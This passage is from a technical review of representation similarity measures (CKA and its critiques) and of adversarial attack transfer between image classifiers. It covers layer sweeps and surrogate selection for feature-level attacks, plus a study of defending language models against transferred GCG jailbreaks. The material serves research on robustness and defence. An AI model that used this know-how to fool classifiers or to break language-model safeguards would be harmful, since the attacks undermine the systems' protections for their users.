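These correspondences depend on the training data. Raghu and colleagues found that their larger ViTs, when trained only on ImageNet, did not learn to attend locally in their early layers. Since the local heads are the ones that resemble a ResNet, such ViTs probably match ResNets less well near the input. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) compared the two families after training on small datasets and found that the ViT needed more layers than the ResNet to reach the same representation. In the case closest to Raghu and colleagues'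 result, the top layers of the ViT still matched nothing in the ResNet. Most transfer experiments use models trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than JFT-300M, so the depths in the table are only a rough guide for those experiments.

### Criticisms of CKA and the replies

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the weakness to low-variance directions in a real network. They deleted principal components from the activations of a layer in BERT, a language model, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted how many components they had to delete before a measure rated the damaged layer as more different from the original than the same layer in a copy trained from another random start. To measure the effect of the deletions, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect positive or negative sentiment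 from the activations. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance is 50%. The table gives their results for the last layer.

| Measure | Components deleted before the measure registers it | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Ding and colleagues recommend it as the most consistent measure overall. It gives less extra weight to high-variance directions than CKA does, but the improvement can be small. In the four-image example with the stretched unit, the Procrustes distance is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the two layers still look nearly identical.

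Ding and colleagues also found that CKA did best on BERT when they ranked layers from different depths and random initializations by similarity to a reference layer. Its rankings tracked differences in probe accuracy with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks. CCA-based measures did worst on BERT because they were too sensitive to the random initialization. On small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CKA and Procrustes were about equal, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51.

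One of their image experiments is closer to an attacker's situation. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-14 and measured each copy's accuracy on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or changed contrast. They then checked whether similarity between hidden layers on clean images predicted the differences in accuracy on corrupted ones. The average rank correlation was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes, so neither was a useful predictor. The copies may have differed too little in accuracy for any measure to predict the differences, and random corruptions aren't adversarial perturbations. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of using similarity on clean images to predict behaviour on altered ones.

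Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show that CKA can also be far too low. They take a set of activations, copy it, and move some of the points in the copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\|x\|^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{dim}_{PR}(X)}$$

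where S is the set of points that stay put, ρ is their share of all points, and dim_PR is an estimate of how many directions the activations really use. Moving a single point away from all the others gives the same formula, with that point as S, because only relative positions matter after centring. If the first image in the example moves from (1, 0) to somewhere very far along the same axis, the formula gives ⅓ × 1 × √2, or 0.47. With 10,000 images spread out in a similar way, one outlier would bring the score down to about 0.0001, although the other 9,999 images haven't moved relative to each other.

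The shift might make no difference to the network, because the next layer can ignore it if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also show that if a flat boundary separates two groups of images, moving one group away can lower CKA without changing the boundary or the margin. They then used an optimisation procedure to raise or lower CKA substantially in trained networks without much effect on what the networks did. Large models give a natural example. Earlier work cited by Davari and colleagues found that a few dominant images with shared characteristics caused the high CKA between the later layers of these models.

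Both problems come from weighting by variance, which Kornblith and colleagues chose deliberately. They argue that the scale of a direction carries information, since separately trained networks develop similar large components and gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first. This is a good defence for comparing networks on ordinary images, but a weaker one for adversarial images, whose activations needn't have the usual scale along each direction. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether other weightings would suit some purposes better.

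Another criticism of CKA is that it overstates similarity in early layers, because images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two effectively random networks by adding heavy random noise to the weights of ResNet-18, and found a CKA of 0.99 between their first layers. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95. Cui and colleagues then subtracted the part of each layer's image similarities that could be predicted from the similarities between the input images. The trained pair then scored higher than the random pair, as expected, at 0.72 against 0.43.

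Their larger test is some of the better evidence that networks share features as far as the middle. They compared an ImageNet ResNet-18 with 50 ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and tested at each of the eight blocks whether the similarity was higher than between random networks. At the third and fourth blocks, the corrected score distinguished all 50 trained pairs from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished none. From the fifth block on, neither score did. The correction lowers the scores in early layers, but it also reveals similarity up to halfway through the network that ordinary CKA did not detect.

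Small samples also inflate CKA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that the standard formula gives high scores to unrelated random data when units greatly outnumber images. For two independent sets of random activations, each with P units and N images, an approximation they quote gives a score of P/(P + N + 1). The output of ResNet-50's third stage has 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 numbers per image, so random data with that many units would score about 0.95 even with 10,000 images. Real activations are much more correlated than random numbers, so the inflation is probably smaller in practice. It may still account for part of the 0.99 that Cui and colleagues computed from 20 images.

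The bias in CKA has a straightforward fix. Kornblith and colleagues added a debiased version in an update to their paper, and Murphy and colleagues found that it stayed near zero for random data. Raghu and colleagues approximated the unbiased estimate by averaging over small batches, a method they took from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). The bias therefore shouldn't affect their comparison of ResNets and ViTs much, though the problems with outliers and low-variance directions still apply. Readers of other studies need to check which version of CKA was used, because Murphy and colleagues found biased CKA still appearing in publications years after the fix.

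### Training objectives and convergence

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation as they improve, whatever their training data, architecture or objective. If this were true of hidden layers in general, attackers would have reason to expect any two strong models to share features.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) tests how much such similarity depends on the images used to measure it. The study computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, from ordinary photographs to medical scans. The pairwise scores on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.76 with those on another, so the ranking of model pairs carried over fairly well, but the scores often changed. A version of CKA that focuses on close neighbours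 and a third measure based on correlations gave similar results.

The training objective mattered more than architecture or model size. Models trained to match images with captions had the representations most similar to each other, regardless of architecture or training data. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were less alike, but their similarity scores were the most consistent across datasets. Supervised classifiers had the least consistent scores. The effect of the objective is hard to separate from that of the data, because only the image-text models were trained on the largest datasets.

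Similarity scores between supervised models are inconsistent across datasets, which matters for transfer attacks because they mostly use supervised classifiers. Two networks' similarity on CIFAR-10 or a set of flower pictures may be a poor guide to their similarity on ImageNet, so an attacker who relies on CKA should compute it on images like the ones to be attacked.

The study also gives only partial support to the idea that accurate models converge on similar representations. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, two models that both did well usually had similar representations. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low similarity, so there seem to be several good ways to classify varied photographs.

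The study's main limitation for choosing a middle layer is that it compared representations at or near the end of each network. It could have missed convergence in the middle layers, or differences there that disappear by the end. Its finding on architecture also seems to conflict with that of Raghu and colleagues, who found striking differences between ResNets and ViTs. But they compared layers at every depth and used mostly supervised models trained on the same data, so the models differed mainly in architecture. A typical transfer experiment is closer to their setup because its surrogate and target are both supervised and trained on the same images.

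Low CKA scores between accurate models are consistent with the successful stitches in the 2026 study of large vision models, because CKA weights directions by variance and a connector can rescale them. An attacker has no connector in the target to do this rescaling, and the perturbation has to work through the target's own early layers.

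## Whether similar networks are fooled by the same images

If attacks transfer because networks share features (claim (b)), adversarial images should transfer best between networks with the most similar hidden layers. Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested this prediction using CKA in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*.

### Similarity across twenty convolutional networks

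Klause and Bunzel took 20 pretrained convolutional networks from the torchvision software library. These were AlexNet, six versions of VGG, four ResNets, three DenseNets, four RegNets (a later residual family) and two small networks designed for efficiency, SqueezeNet and MNASNet. They computed CKA between the layers of each pair of networks and reduced the results to one score per pair.

The scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They ranged from 0.32, for a VGG-11 and DenseNet-201, to 0.57, for SqueezeNet and MNASNet. Each score appears to be an average over all pairs of layers, so it includes comparisons between the first layers of one network and the last layers of the other. Klause and Bunzel therefore also calculated a version that averages only layers at similar relative depths. This version ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and was high within the VGG, ResNet and RegNet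 families.

Similarity was highest in the first layers, lowest in the middle and slightly higher again at the end, which counts against claim (a). The contrast with the early layers is probably smaller than it looks, since Cui and colleagues showed that CKA overstates similarity near the input. Also, the first item in every network was DataParallel, a software wrapper for running a network on several graphics cards. Its output is normally the output of the whole network, so the score at that position may measure the similarity of final predictions.

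Layers at the same relative depth were the most similar on average, which gives claim (c) some support within convolutional networks.

### An unclear measure of success

Klause and Bunzel then ran 14 attack settings on each network and tested the altered images on the others. The table shows the average success of some of these transferred attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
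| Projected gradient descent (PGD), many small steps | 46% | 75% |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one step | 64% | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2 version) | 93% | 93% |
| DeepFool | 92% | |
| Boundary Attack | | 94% |

These numbers are strange. Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones, yet they score higher. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so the altered image ends up just past the surrogate's decision boundary. Another network's boundary is usually in a slightly different place, so these images should transfer poorly.

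Klause and Bunzel do not define "success" or give the perturbation budget or the set of images. The table would make more sense if "success" were the share of images that the target still classified correctly. The networks they rank as most vulnerable, the largest RegNet and ResNet-152, are the most accurate of the 20 on ordinary images, and the two they rank as least vulnerable, SqueezeNet and AlexNet, are the least accurate. If so, their conclusion that larger networks are easier to fool would be backwards.

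One result fits neither reading. The reported success rate for direct attacks on the networks averaged 87.06% for targeted attacks and 87.07% for untargeted ones. Direct attacks should succeed more often than transferred ones, and they should leave far fewer than 87% of images correctly classified. The figure barely changes with the type of attack, so it may reflect a property of the networks, such as their accuracy on unaltered images.

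### CKA as a predictor of transfer

For each surrogate and attack, Klause and Bunzel correlated the surrogate's similarity to the other networks with the success of the transferred attack. They found possible correlations for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets or RegNets. No attack showed a consistent correlation across architectures. Some of the strongest correlations came from PGD and FGSM attacks computed on AlexNet, but their success varied by only 7 points between targets. Klause and Bunzel concluded that small differences in success and similarity could explain the apparent correlations.

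They also took the absolute values of the correlations, so a surrogate whose attacks worked worse on similar networks would count as evidence for a link. Network size could produce correlations in both directions, because similarity fell as the difference in number of layers grew and reported success rose with the size of the target. The networks most similar to a small surrogate such as AlexNet would tend to be small, with low reported success, while those most similar to a large DenseNet would tend to be large, with high reported success.

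Klause and Bunzel next trained a decision tree, a model that predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no splits, on the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The tree predicted success well only for black-box attacks (which use a model's outputs but not its gradients) and Carlini-Wagner attacks. For the targeted versions, 96% and 91% of its predictions, respectively, were within one percentage point of the true rate, with a mean squared error close to zero.

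An error close to zero means little here, because the success rates of these attacks had a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points. Guessing the average every time would give a mean squared error of about 0.03², or 0.0009. The same strategy for untargeted PGD, with a standard deviation of 19 points, would give 0.036, 40 times as large.

The tree still reduced the error by 94% to 99% compared with guessing the average, but it may have done so without learning anything about similarity. Layer counts largely identify a network, and if the split was by pairs, nearly every target in the test set also appeared in training with other surrogates. The tree could therefore have learned a typical success rate for each target. This would be especially easy if "success" meant remaining accuracy, because an attack that hardly transfers leaves each target near its usual accuracy. A tree trained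 on layer counts alone would have tested this explanation, but Klause and Bunzel do not report one.

For PGD and FGSM, where success varied most between networks, the tree did worse than guessing the average.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* nevertheless relies on these results. It proposes that companies test a new model with attacks from at least one surrogate that has high CKA with it and at least one that has low CKA. The reasoning is that similar networks share more adversarial images, so a mixture of surrogates should cover more of the possible attacks. It suggests thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35, taken from the range that Klause and Bunzel found. Each is two standard deviations from their mean, so probably only about four of their 190 pairs would pass each threshold, and most of the 20 networks would have no surrogate that is similar enough. The proposal includes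 no experiment and cites Klause and Bunzel as evidence that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks.

### Measuring similarity by transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, reversed the approach and used transfer to define how similar two networks are. Their score for networks A and B is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|} \sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \big( \mathbb{I}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbb{I}[B(x_A) \neq y] \big) \Big\}$$

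where X_AB is the set of images that both networks classify correctly, y is the correct label, and x_A and x_B are versions of x altered to fool A and B. Each 𝕀 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and ε_s is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Apart from the logarithm, the score is the percentage of images that transfer, averaged over both directions.

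Hwang and colleagues applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy (79% to 83%), using 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. They also trained copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, in different ways. The table shows approximate transfer rates, converted back from their average scores.

| Networks compared | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
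| Same architecture, different optimiser settings | 57% | 68% |
| Same architecture, different training methods | 26% | 31% |
| All 69 architectures | 15% | 15% |

Of the 13 design features examined, the basic type of network (such as convolutional or transformer) mattered most. The design of the input layer, which first processes the pixels, mattered about as much as the type of normalisation or the use of attention. Grouping networks by transfer put the convolutional ConvNeXt-T in the same group as the transformer Swin-T. Both first divide the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which suggests that transfer depends partly on processing well before the middle layers.

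These results broadly match the CKA studies, in which copies of a network were similar and ResNets differed from vision transformers. But they can't show that shared features cause transfer, because the similarity score is a measure of transfer. Hwang and colleagues compared the score with two other measures based on decision boundaries, rather than with the similarity of hidden layers.

### Adversarially trained networks

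Adversarial training teaches a network to resist adversarial images by training it on them. In 2022, Jones and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained this way on ImageNet had highly similar representations, even when their architectures differed, while ordinary networks did not. If claim (b) is right, adversarial images should transfer especially well between adversarially trained networks.

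Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison at the penultimate layer with CKA and three other measures. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only a measure based on nearest neighbours showed a significant relationship with robustness. Even on ImageNet, the networks' predictions agreed less as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike.

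*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tested whether two networks ignore the same changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, ResNets and VGGs shared more of these invariances at the penultimate layer after adversarial training. This measure is closer to what an attacker needs than CKA on ordinary images.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured transfer directly and found that it could be weak between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and stronger between adversarially trained networks with different architectures. Claim (b) predicts this pattern. However, adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, and the similarity studies mostly examined the penultimate layer, so they provide little evidence about the middle layers.

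Wang, Zheng and colleagues also argue that untargeted attacks with the usual budget of 16/255 overstate transfer, because such large changes can damage the content of an image and confuse many networks even if those networks share no weakness. They prefer 4/255, and count only images that every network being compared classifies correctly before the attack. Their objection to the larger budget also applies to many tests of feature-level attacks.

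### Training networks to be less alike

A stronger test of claim (b) is to change the similarity between two networks and measure the effect on transfer. *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trained pairs of convolutional image classifiers in parallel, with an extra term in the training objective that reduced the correlation between their features at a hidden layer. Transfer was considerably lower between these networks than between pairs trained without the term. The difference shrank at larger budgets, which the paper suggests may be because the altered images no longer resembled the training data. This is the best evidence here that shared features contribute to transfer between image classifiers, although the extra term may also have changed the networks in other ways.

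Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, tried a similar idea with language models. They used jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. Most of the tests used GCG, which adds a string of tokens to a prompt and optimises that string on a model the attacker holds.

They first measured whether CKA at the middle layer predicted transfer. The rank correlation between the two was +0.91 for models of the same family and −0.34 for models of different families, so across families, more similar models were somewhat less likely to be fooled by the same prompts. Three other similarity measures showed the same pattern. If image classifiers behave the same way, CKA could help an attacker choose between two ResNets but mislead one choosing a surrogate for a transformer.

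Wertheizer and colleagues then trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights, to reduce the CKA between a model's representations of harmful prompts and those of a second, frozen model called the anchor. Other terms in the objective trained the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its normal behaviour on harmless ones. In all five models tested, the success rate of transferred attacks fell to 1.1% or less. The largest drop, from 36%, was in Mistral-7B.

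The table shows what happened in Mistral when they changed the weight of the CKA term and kept the other terms fixed.

| Weight of the CKA term | Transfer success | CKA with anchor, harmful prompts | CKA with anchor, same prompts with GCG text | Change in refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.58 | 0.36 | +32 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | 0.28 | 0.35 | +4 points |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.31 | +49 points |

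Transfer disappeared even without the CKA term, so the experiment doesn't show that reducing similarity stopped it. At the chosen weight, the term halved the CKA on plain harmful prompts but barely changed it on the prompts that carried the attack. Its clearest benefit was that the model refused far fewer harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues report that the CKA term alone also brought attack success close to zero. But it damaged the model's ordinary answers, and a model that produces gibberish can't give useful harmful answers either.

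The adapter also reduced the success rate of GCG attacks optimised directly on the defended model, by 36 points for Mistral and 32 for two others. This suggests the training made these models more resistant in general, as well as less like the anchor.

They found that the CKA term worked best at the middle layer. Applying it at 25% depth damaged ordinary answers, and at 62.5% depth up to 20% of attacks succeeded. But this result concerns where a language model decides whether to refuse, and an image classifier has no equivalent of refusal. The decorrelated image classifiers are much more like the networks in transfer attacks.

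### Similarity at the attacked layer

Most of these studies tested attacks that targeted the model's final output but measured similarity at other layers. Klause and Bunzel averaged similarity over many layers, and the work on adversarially trained networks mainly measured it at the penultimate layer. The two training experiments changed a particular hidden layer, but their attacks did not target it.

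Testing claim (b) would require running a layer sweep on a surrogate, measuring how similar each layer is to its best match in the target, and repeating this for many pairs of networks. None of the studies above did this. In Klause and Bunzel's profile, similarity was lowest in the middle layers, so the result might go against claim (b).

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, come closest to isolating a single layer. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. When they optimised a perturbation of the pixels, it transferred well between the networks. When they instead added a perturbation to the activations at one hidden layer, and then added the same perturbation at that layer in another network, it transferred occasionally at the first layer they tested and rarely or not at all at the others.

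They explain this with two networks that compute the same function using different internal coordinates. Suppose the first network's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its hidden representation and w is a list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, so the two outputs are always equal. Adding δ to the first representation changes the output by w · δ, but adding it to the second changes it by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the width of ResNet-18's last hidden layer, the strongest attack on the first network has on average about 3.5% as much effect on the second, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. The linear CKA score between these two layers would still be 1.

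A feature-level attack avoids this problem because it changes the pixels, and the target's own early layers convert them into its own coordinates.

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) found that highly transferable attacks cause large disruptions in the target network's intermediate features. But this is weak evidence that the networks share features, since any attack that changes the target's label must change at least some of the features that determine the label.

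## Layer sweeps on convolutional and residual networks

An attacker can use a layer sweep to find the layer that transfers best without knowing what two networks share. Inkawhich and colleagues ran sweeps with their targeted Activation Attack.

### The shape of the curve

Inkawhich and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with test errors between 4.7% and 6.6%. They used DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 as surrogates and tested each one's altered images on the other two networks. They ran the main sweep at a perturbation budget of 0.07, the largest they tried, and report that their conclusions also held at the smaller budgets.

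The best layer was number 21 in DenseNet-121, where layers are numbered 0 to 22, and number 6 in VGG-19, where they are numbered 0 to 14. According to the *Supplemental Material* by Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, layer 21 is the end of DenseNet-121's fourth and last dense block, so only the final classifier comes after it, and layer 6 is VGG-19's ninth convolution. Counting only layers with trainable weights, the best layer was 99% of the way through DenseNet-121 and 53% of the way through VGG-19.

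On ImageNet, they swept the layers of a pretrained DenseNet-121 and tested the adversarial images on ResNet-50. The early and middle layers now transferred better than the late ones. They chose layer 7, the end of the second dense block, which is 31% of the way through the network. The table compares the best layer in each sweep with a targeted momentum attack on the class scores, the strongest of their ordinary attacks. The target model is always ResNet-50.

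| Surrogate and data | Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Class scores | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| | Layer 21 | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Class scores | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| | Layer 6 | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Class scores | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| | Layer 7 | 80.6% | 2.6% |

On ImageNet, the feature-level attack caused many more mistakes than the ordinary one but rarely produced the chosen label. Even on the surrogate, it produced that label for only 20% of images. Although the attack was targeted, layer 7 is therefore the best layer mainly for causing mistakes of any kind.

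Changing the target did not change the shape of the curve. Against both targets on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 did best in its deeper layers and VGG-19 in its middle layers. Two later studies of targeted attacks found the same on ImageNet, one with six pairs of networks and the other with twelve. An attacker can therefore run the sweep against a stand-in target and use the best layer against the real one.

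The finding is also relevant to claim (b), that attacks on middle layers transfer because networks share features there. If sharing determined the best layer, the peak should move when the target changes, because different targets share different features with the surrogate. A peak that stays at the same layer suggests that a property of the surrogate's own layers determines it. But all the targets in these three studies were convolutional networks trained on the same data as the surrogate, so they might all resemble it in the same way. The researchers also judged by eye how similar the curves were. The height of the curve does depend on the target, so sharing could still affect how many images transfer, even if it doesn't determine which layer is best.

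### Targeted attacks on ImageNet networks

The Activation Attack aims at a single image of the chosen class, which may explain its weak targeted results on ImageNet. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, by Inkawhich and three co-authors, targets the whole class instead. For each layer and class, they trained a probe, a small neural network that uses the layer's output to estimate the probability that an image belongs to that class. The attack changes the image to raise this probability for the chosen class. The strongest version also pushes the layer's output away from its original value.

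A probe for every class at every layer would have taken a lot of compute, so they picked ten ImageNet classes, including goose, fire truck and parachute, and ran targeted attacks on images of each class towards the other nine, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They used DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, each as a surrogate for the other two.

The best layer in DenseNet-121 was number 7, with an average targeted success of 34%. In ResNet-50 it was number 8, with 18%, and in VGG-19 it was number 5, with 2.3%. The study numbers layers differently from the 2019 sweep, so layer 7 is not the same layer in both. The best DenseNet-121 layer is the end of the third dense block, 72% of the way through the network. The best ResNet-50 layer is the fifth of six blocks in the third stage (74%), and the best VGG-19 layer is the second of four convolutions in the last group (74%).

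This is the best support in any of these sweeps for claim (c), that the best relative depth is the same for every architecture. The best layers in a plain network, a residual network and a densely connected network were within two percentage points of each other in relative depth, and close to the 72% and 73% that Huang and colleagues chose for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. All three layers also output 14 by 14 maps, so map size would have been as good a guide as relative depth.

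These peaks are deeper in the networks than they look on the plots, where the best layers appear near the middle, 54% to 62% of the way along the horizontal axis. The axis numbers only the layers under attack, and the sweeps started 15% of the way into DenseNet-121, 26% into ResNet-50 and 47% into VGG-19.

The team then trained probes for all 1,000 classes, but only at the best layers of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. With a randomly chosen target class for each image, targeted success was 29% to 31% from DenseNet-121 and 16% to 24% from ResNet-50. These rates are close to the ten-class results and far above the 1% to 3% achieved by the momentum attack on class scores. The team concluded that their choice of layers was still valid, but they did not attack any other layer with 1,000 classes, so the check shows only that the attack still works at the layers they had already picked.

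In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) objected that the Activation Attack compares two representations position by position, so it treats a dog on the left of a picture as different from a dog on the right. Their attacks instead compare statistics that ignore position, such as the mean and variance of each feature map. They swept the layers of four ImageNet surrogates at a perturbation budget of 0.07, using 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly.

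DenseNet-121 transferred better the deeper they went, while ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 peaked at what they call middle layers. With random chosen labels, the best layers were:

- DenseNet-121: the fourteenth of sixteen layers in the last dense block (96%)
- ResNet-50: the fifth block of the third stage (74%)
- VGG-19: the first convolution of the last group (68%)
- Inception-v3: the block called Mixed_6c (56%, counting along the longest path through each block)

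For ResNet-50, this is the block that did best in the 2020 sweep, and for VGG-19 it is one convolution earlier. Two quite different objectives therefore worked best at almost the same layers in these networks, but not in DenseNet-121. The best layer in that network was 31%, 72% and 96% of the way through in the three ImageNet studies. All three attacks were targeted, the budgets were nearly equal, and the DenseNet-121 was probably the same pretrained copy. The main differences are the objective and how the 2019 layer was chosen, which was mostly by the rate of wrong labels of any kind.

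Gao and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the chosen label, from the most likely wrong label for an image to the least likely. They report that the trend across layers stayed the same. In the main text, however, the best layers for the most likely wrong label are much deeper than those for random labels. They are at 92% of the depth of ResNet-50, 84% of VGG-19 and 85% of Inception-v3, well past the middle of each network. The appendix contradicts these figures, listing the same best layers for this experiment as for random labels.

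The two sets of results for DenseNet-121 suggest a labelling mistake. The main text gives results for layer 22 and the appendix for layer 23, but the success rates against ResNet-50 are identical to the second decimal place for two of the four objectives and differ by about a percentage point for the other two. It is unclear which set is right, and therefore whether an easier label moves the peak.

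The difficulty of the target label affects whether a hidden layer is worth attacking. When transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the momentum attack on the class scores produced the most likely wrong label for 52.8% of images, compared with 38.0% for the best feature-level attack. For the hundredth most likely label, the class-score attack succeeded on 5.2% of images and the hidden-layer attack on 11.2%. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares methods rather than layers, but its targeted tests from ResNet-50 agree with the second result, as attacks on hidden representations consistently did better than attacks on the final scores.

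### Untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack only has to disrupt the correct answer, so there is no reason to expect it to work best at the same layer as a targeted one. The clearest untargeted sweep is on Inception-v3, in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The attack weights every number in a layer's output by how much it contributes to the classification, then tries to reduce the weighted total, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

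They attacked six layers, which they divided into shallow, middle and deep.

| Layer | Their description | Relative depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1a, Conv2b | Shallow | 2%, 6% | Weaker transfer |
| Mix4a, Mix5b | Middle | 10%, 17% | Best transfer |
| Mix6a, Mix7a | Deep | 35%, 85% | Best on Inception-v3 itself, weaker transfer |

The relative depths are based on reading "Mix4a" as the fifth convolution, Conv2d_4a_3x3, because Inception-v3 has no mixed block with that number. On that reading, the "middle" layers are in the first fifth of the network. At Mix5b, the attack fooled Inception-v3 itself on 98.1% of images and three other ordinary networks on 77% to 85%.

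The deep layers did best only on the surrogate, so an attacker who chose the layer by testing on their own network would pick one that transfers badly. The sweep skips the layers between Mix5b and Mix6a and between Mix6a and Mix7a, so transfer could peak somewhat deeper than Mix5b.

A more recent ablation appears in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which describes an untargeted attack on important features in Inception-v3. Success rose with depth up to Conv4a on both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. Between Conv4a and Mix6a, it fell slightly on the adversarially trained targets and did not fall much on the ordinary ones. Beyond Mix6a, it dropped sharply on both. The useful range therefore runs from about 10% to 35% of the way through the network, which is broadly what Zhang, Wu and colleagues found.

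Gao and colleagues' targeted attacks on the same architecture did best at Mixed_6c or Mixed_7a, both deeper than the point where the untargeted attacks weaken. The best layer for one kind of attack would probably work badly for the other.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks doesn't explain everything, however. The 2020 sweep also included untargeted versions of its attack, with VGG-19 as the target model and budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The best targeted layers in DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, about three-quarters of the way through, were among the best untargeted layers too. With the best layer for each surrogate, the attack fooled VGG-19 on an average of 37% of images at the smaller budget and 79% at the larger one, 9 and 27 percentage points more than the strongest ordinary attack.

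In the same study, targeted attacks from early layers caused many mistakes but rarely produced the chosen label. A sweep's curve for causing any wrong label can therefore be high across much of the network while its curve for producing the chosen label has a clear peak. Comparing sweeps requires knowing which of the two curves a paper used to pick its best layer.

### Targets trained on other data

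In all the sweeps so far, the surrogate and target were trained on the same dataset. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who has only ImageNet networks and a target trained on different data. Instead of optimising each perturbation separately, they trained a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs an altered version in one pass. They trained it to minimise the cosine similarity between a hidden layer's responses to the original and altered images, with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

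They trained generators against different layers of four surrogates (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) and tested them on three groups of targets:

- "coarse-grained" classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (another set of everyday objects) or SVHN (photographs of house numbers)
- "fine-grained" classifiers that distinguish species of bird, models of car or types of aircraft
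- ordinary ImageNet classifiers

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, attacking the end of the first stage (7% of the way through the network) worked best against the coarse-grained targets. The end of the second stage (22%) worked best against the fine-grained ones, and the end of the last stage (99%) did well against ImageNet targets. In general, attacks on shallow and middle layers transferred better to other datasets, while attacks on deep layers transferred better between ImageNet networks.

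This fits Yosinski and colleagues' experiment and the stitching tests with layers trained on scenes, in which deeper layers were more specific to their training task. The more the target's data differs from the surrogate's, the earlier the layer the attacker has to use to find features the two networks share. The targets' architectures also differed between the three groups, but in the other sweeps the target's architecture hardly affected the shape of the curve, so the data is the more likely cause.

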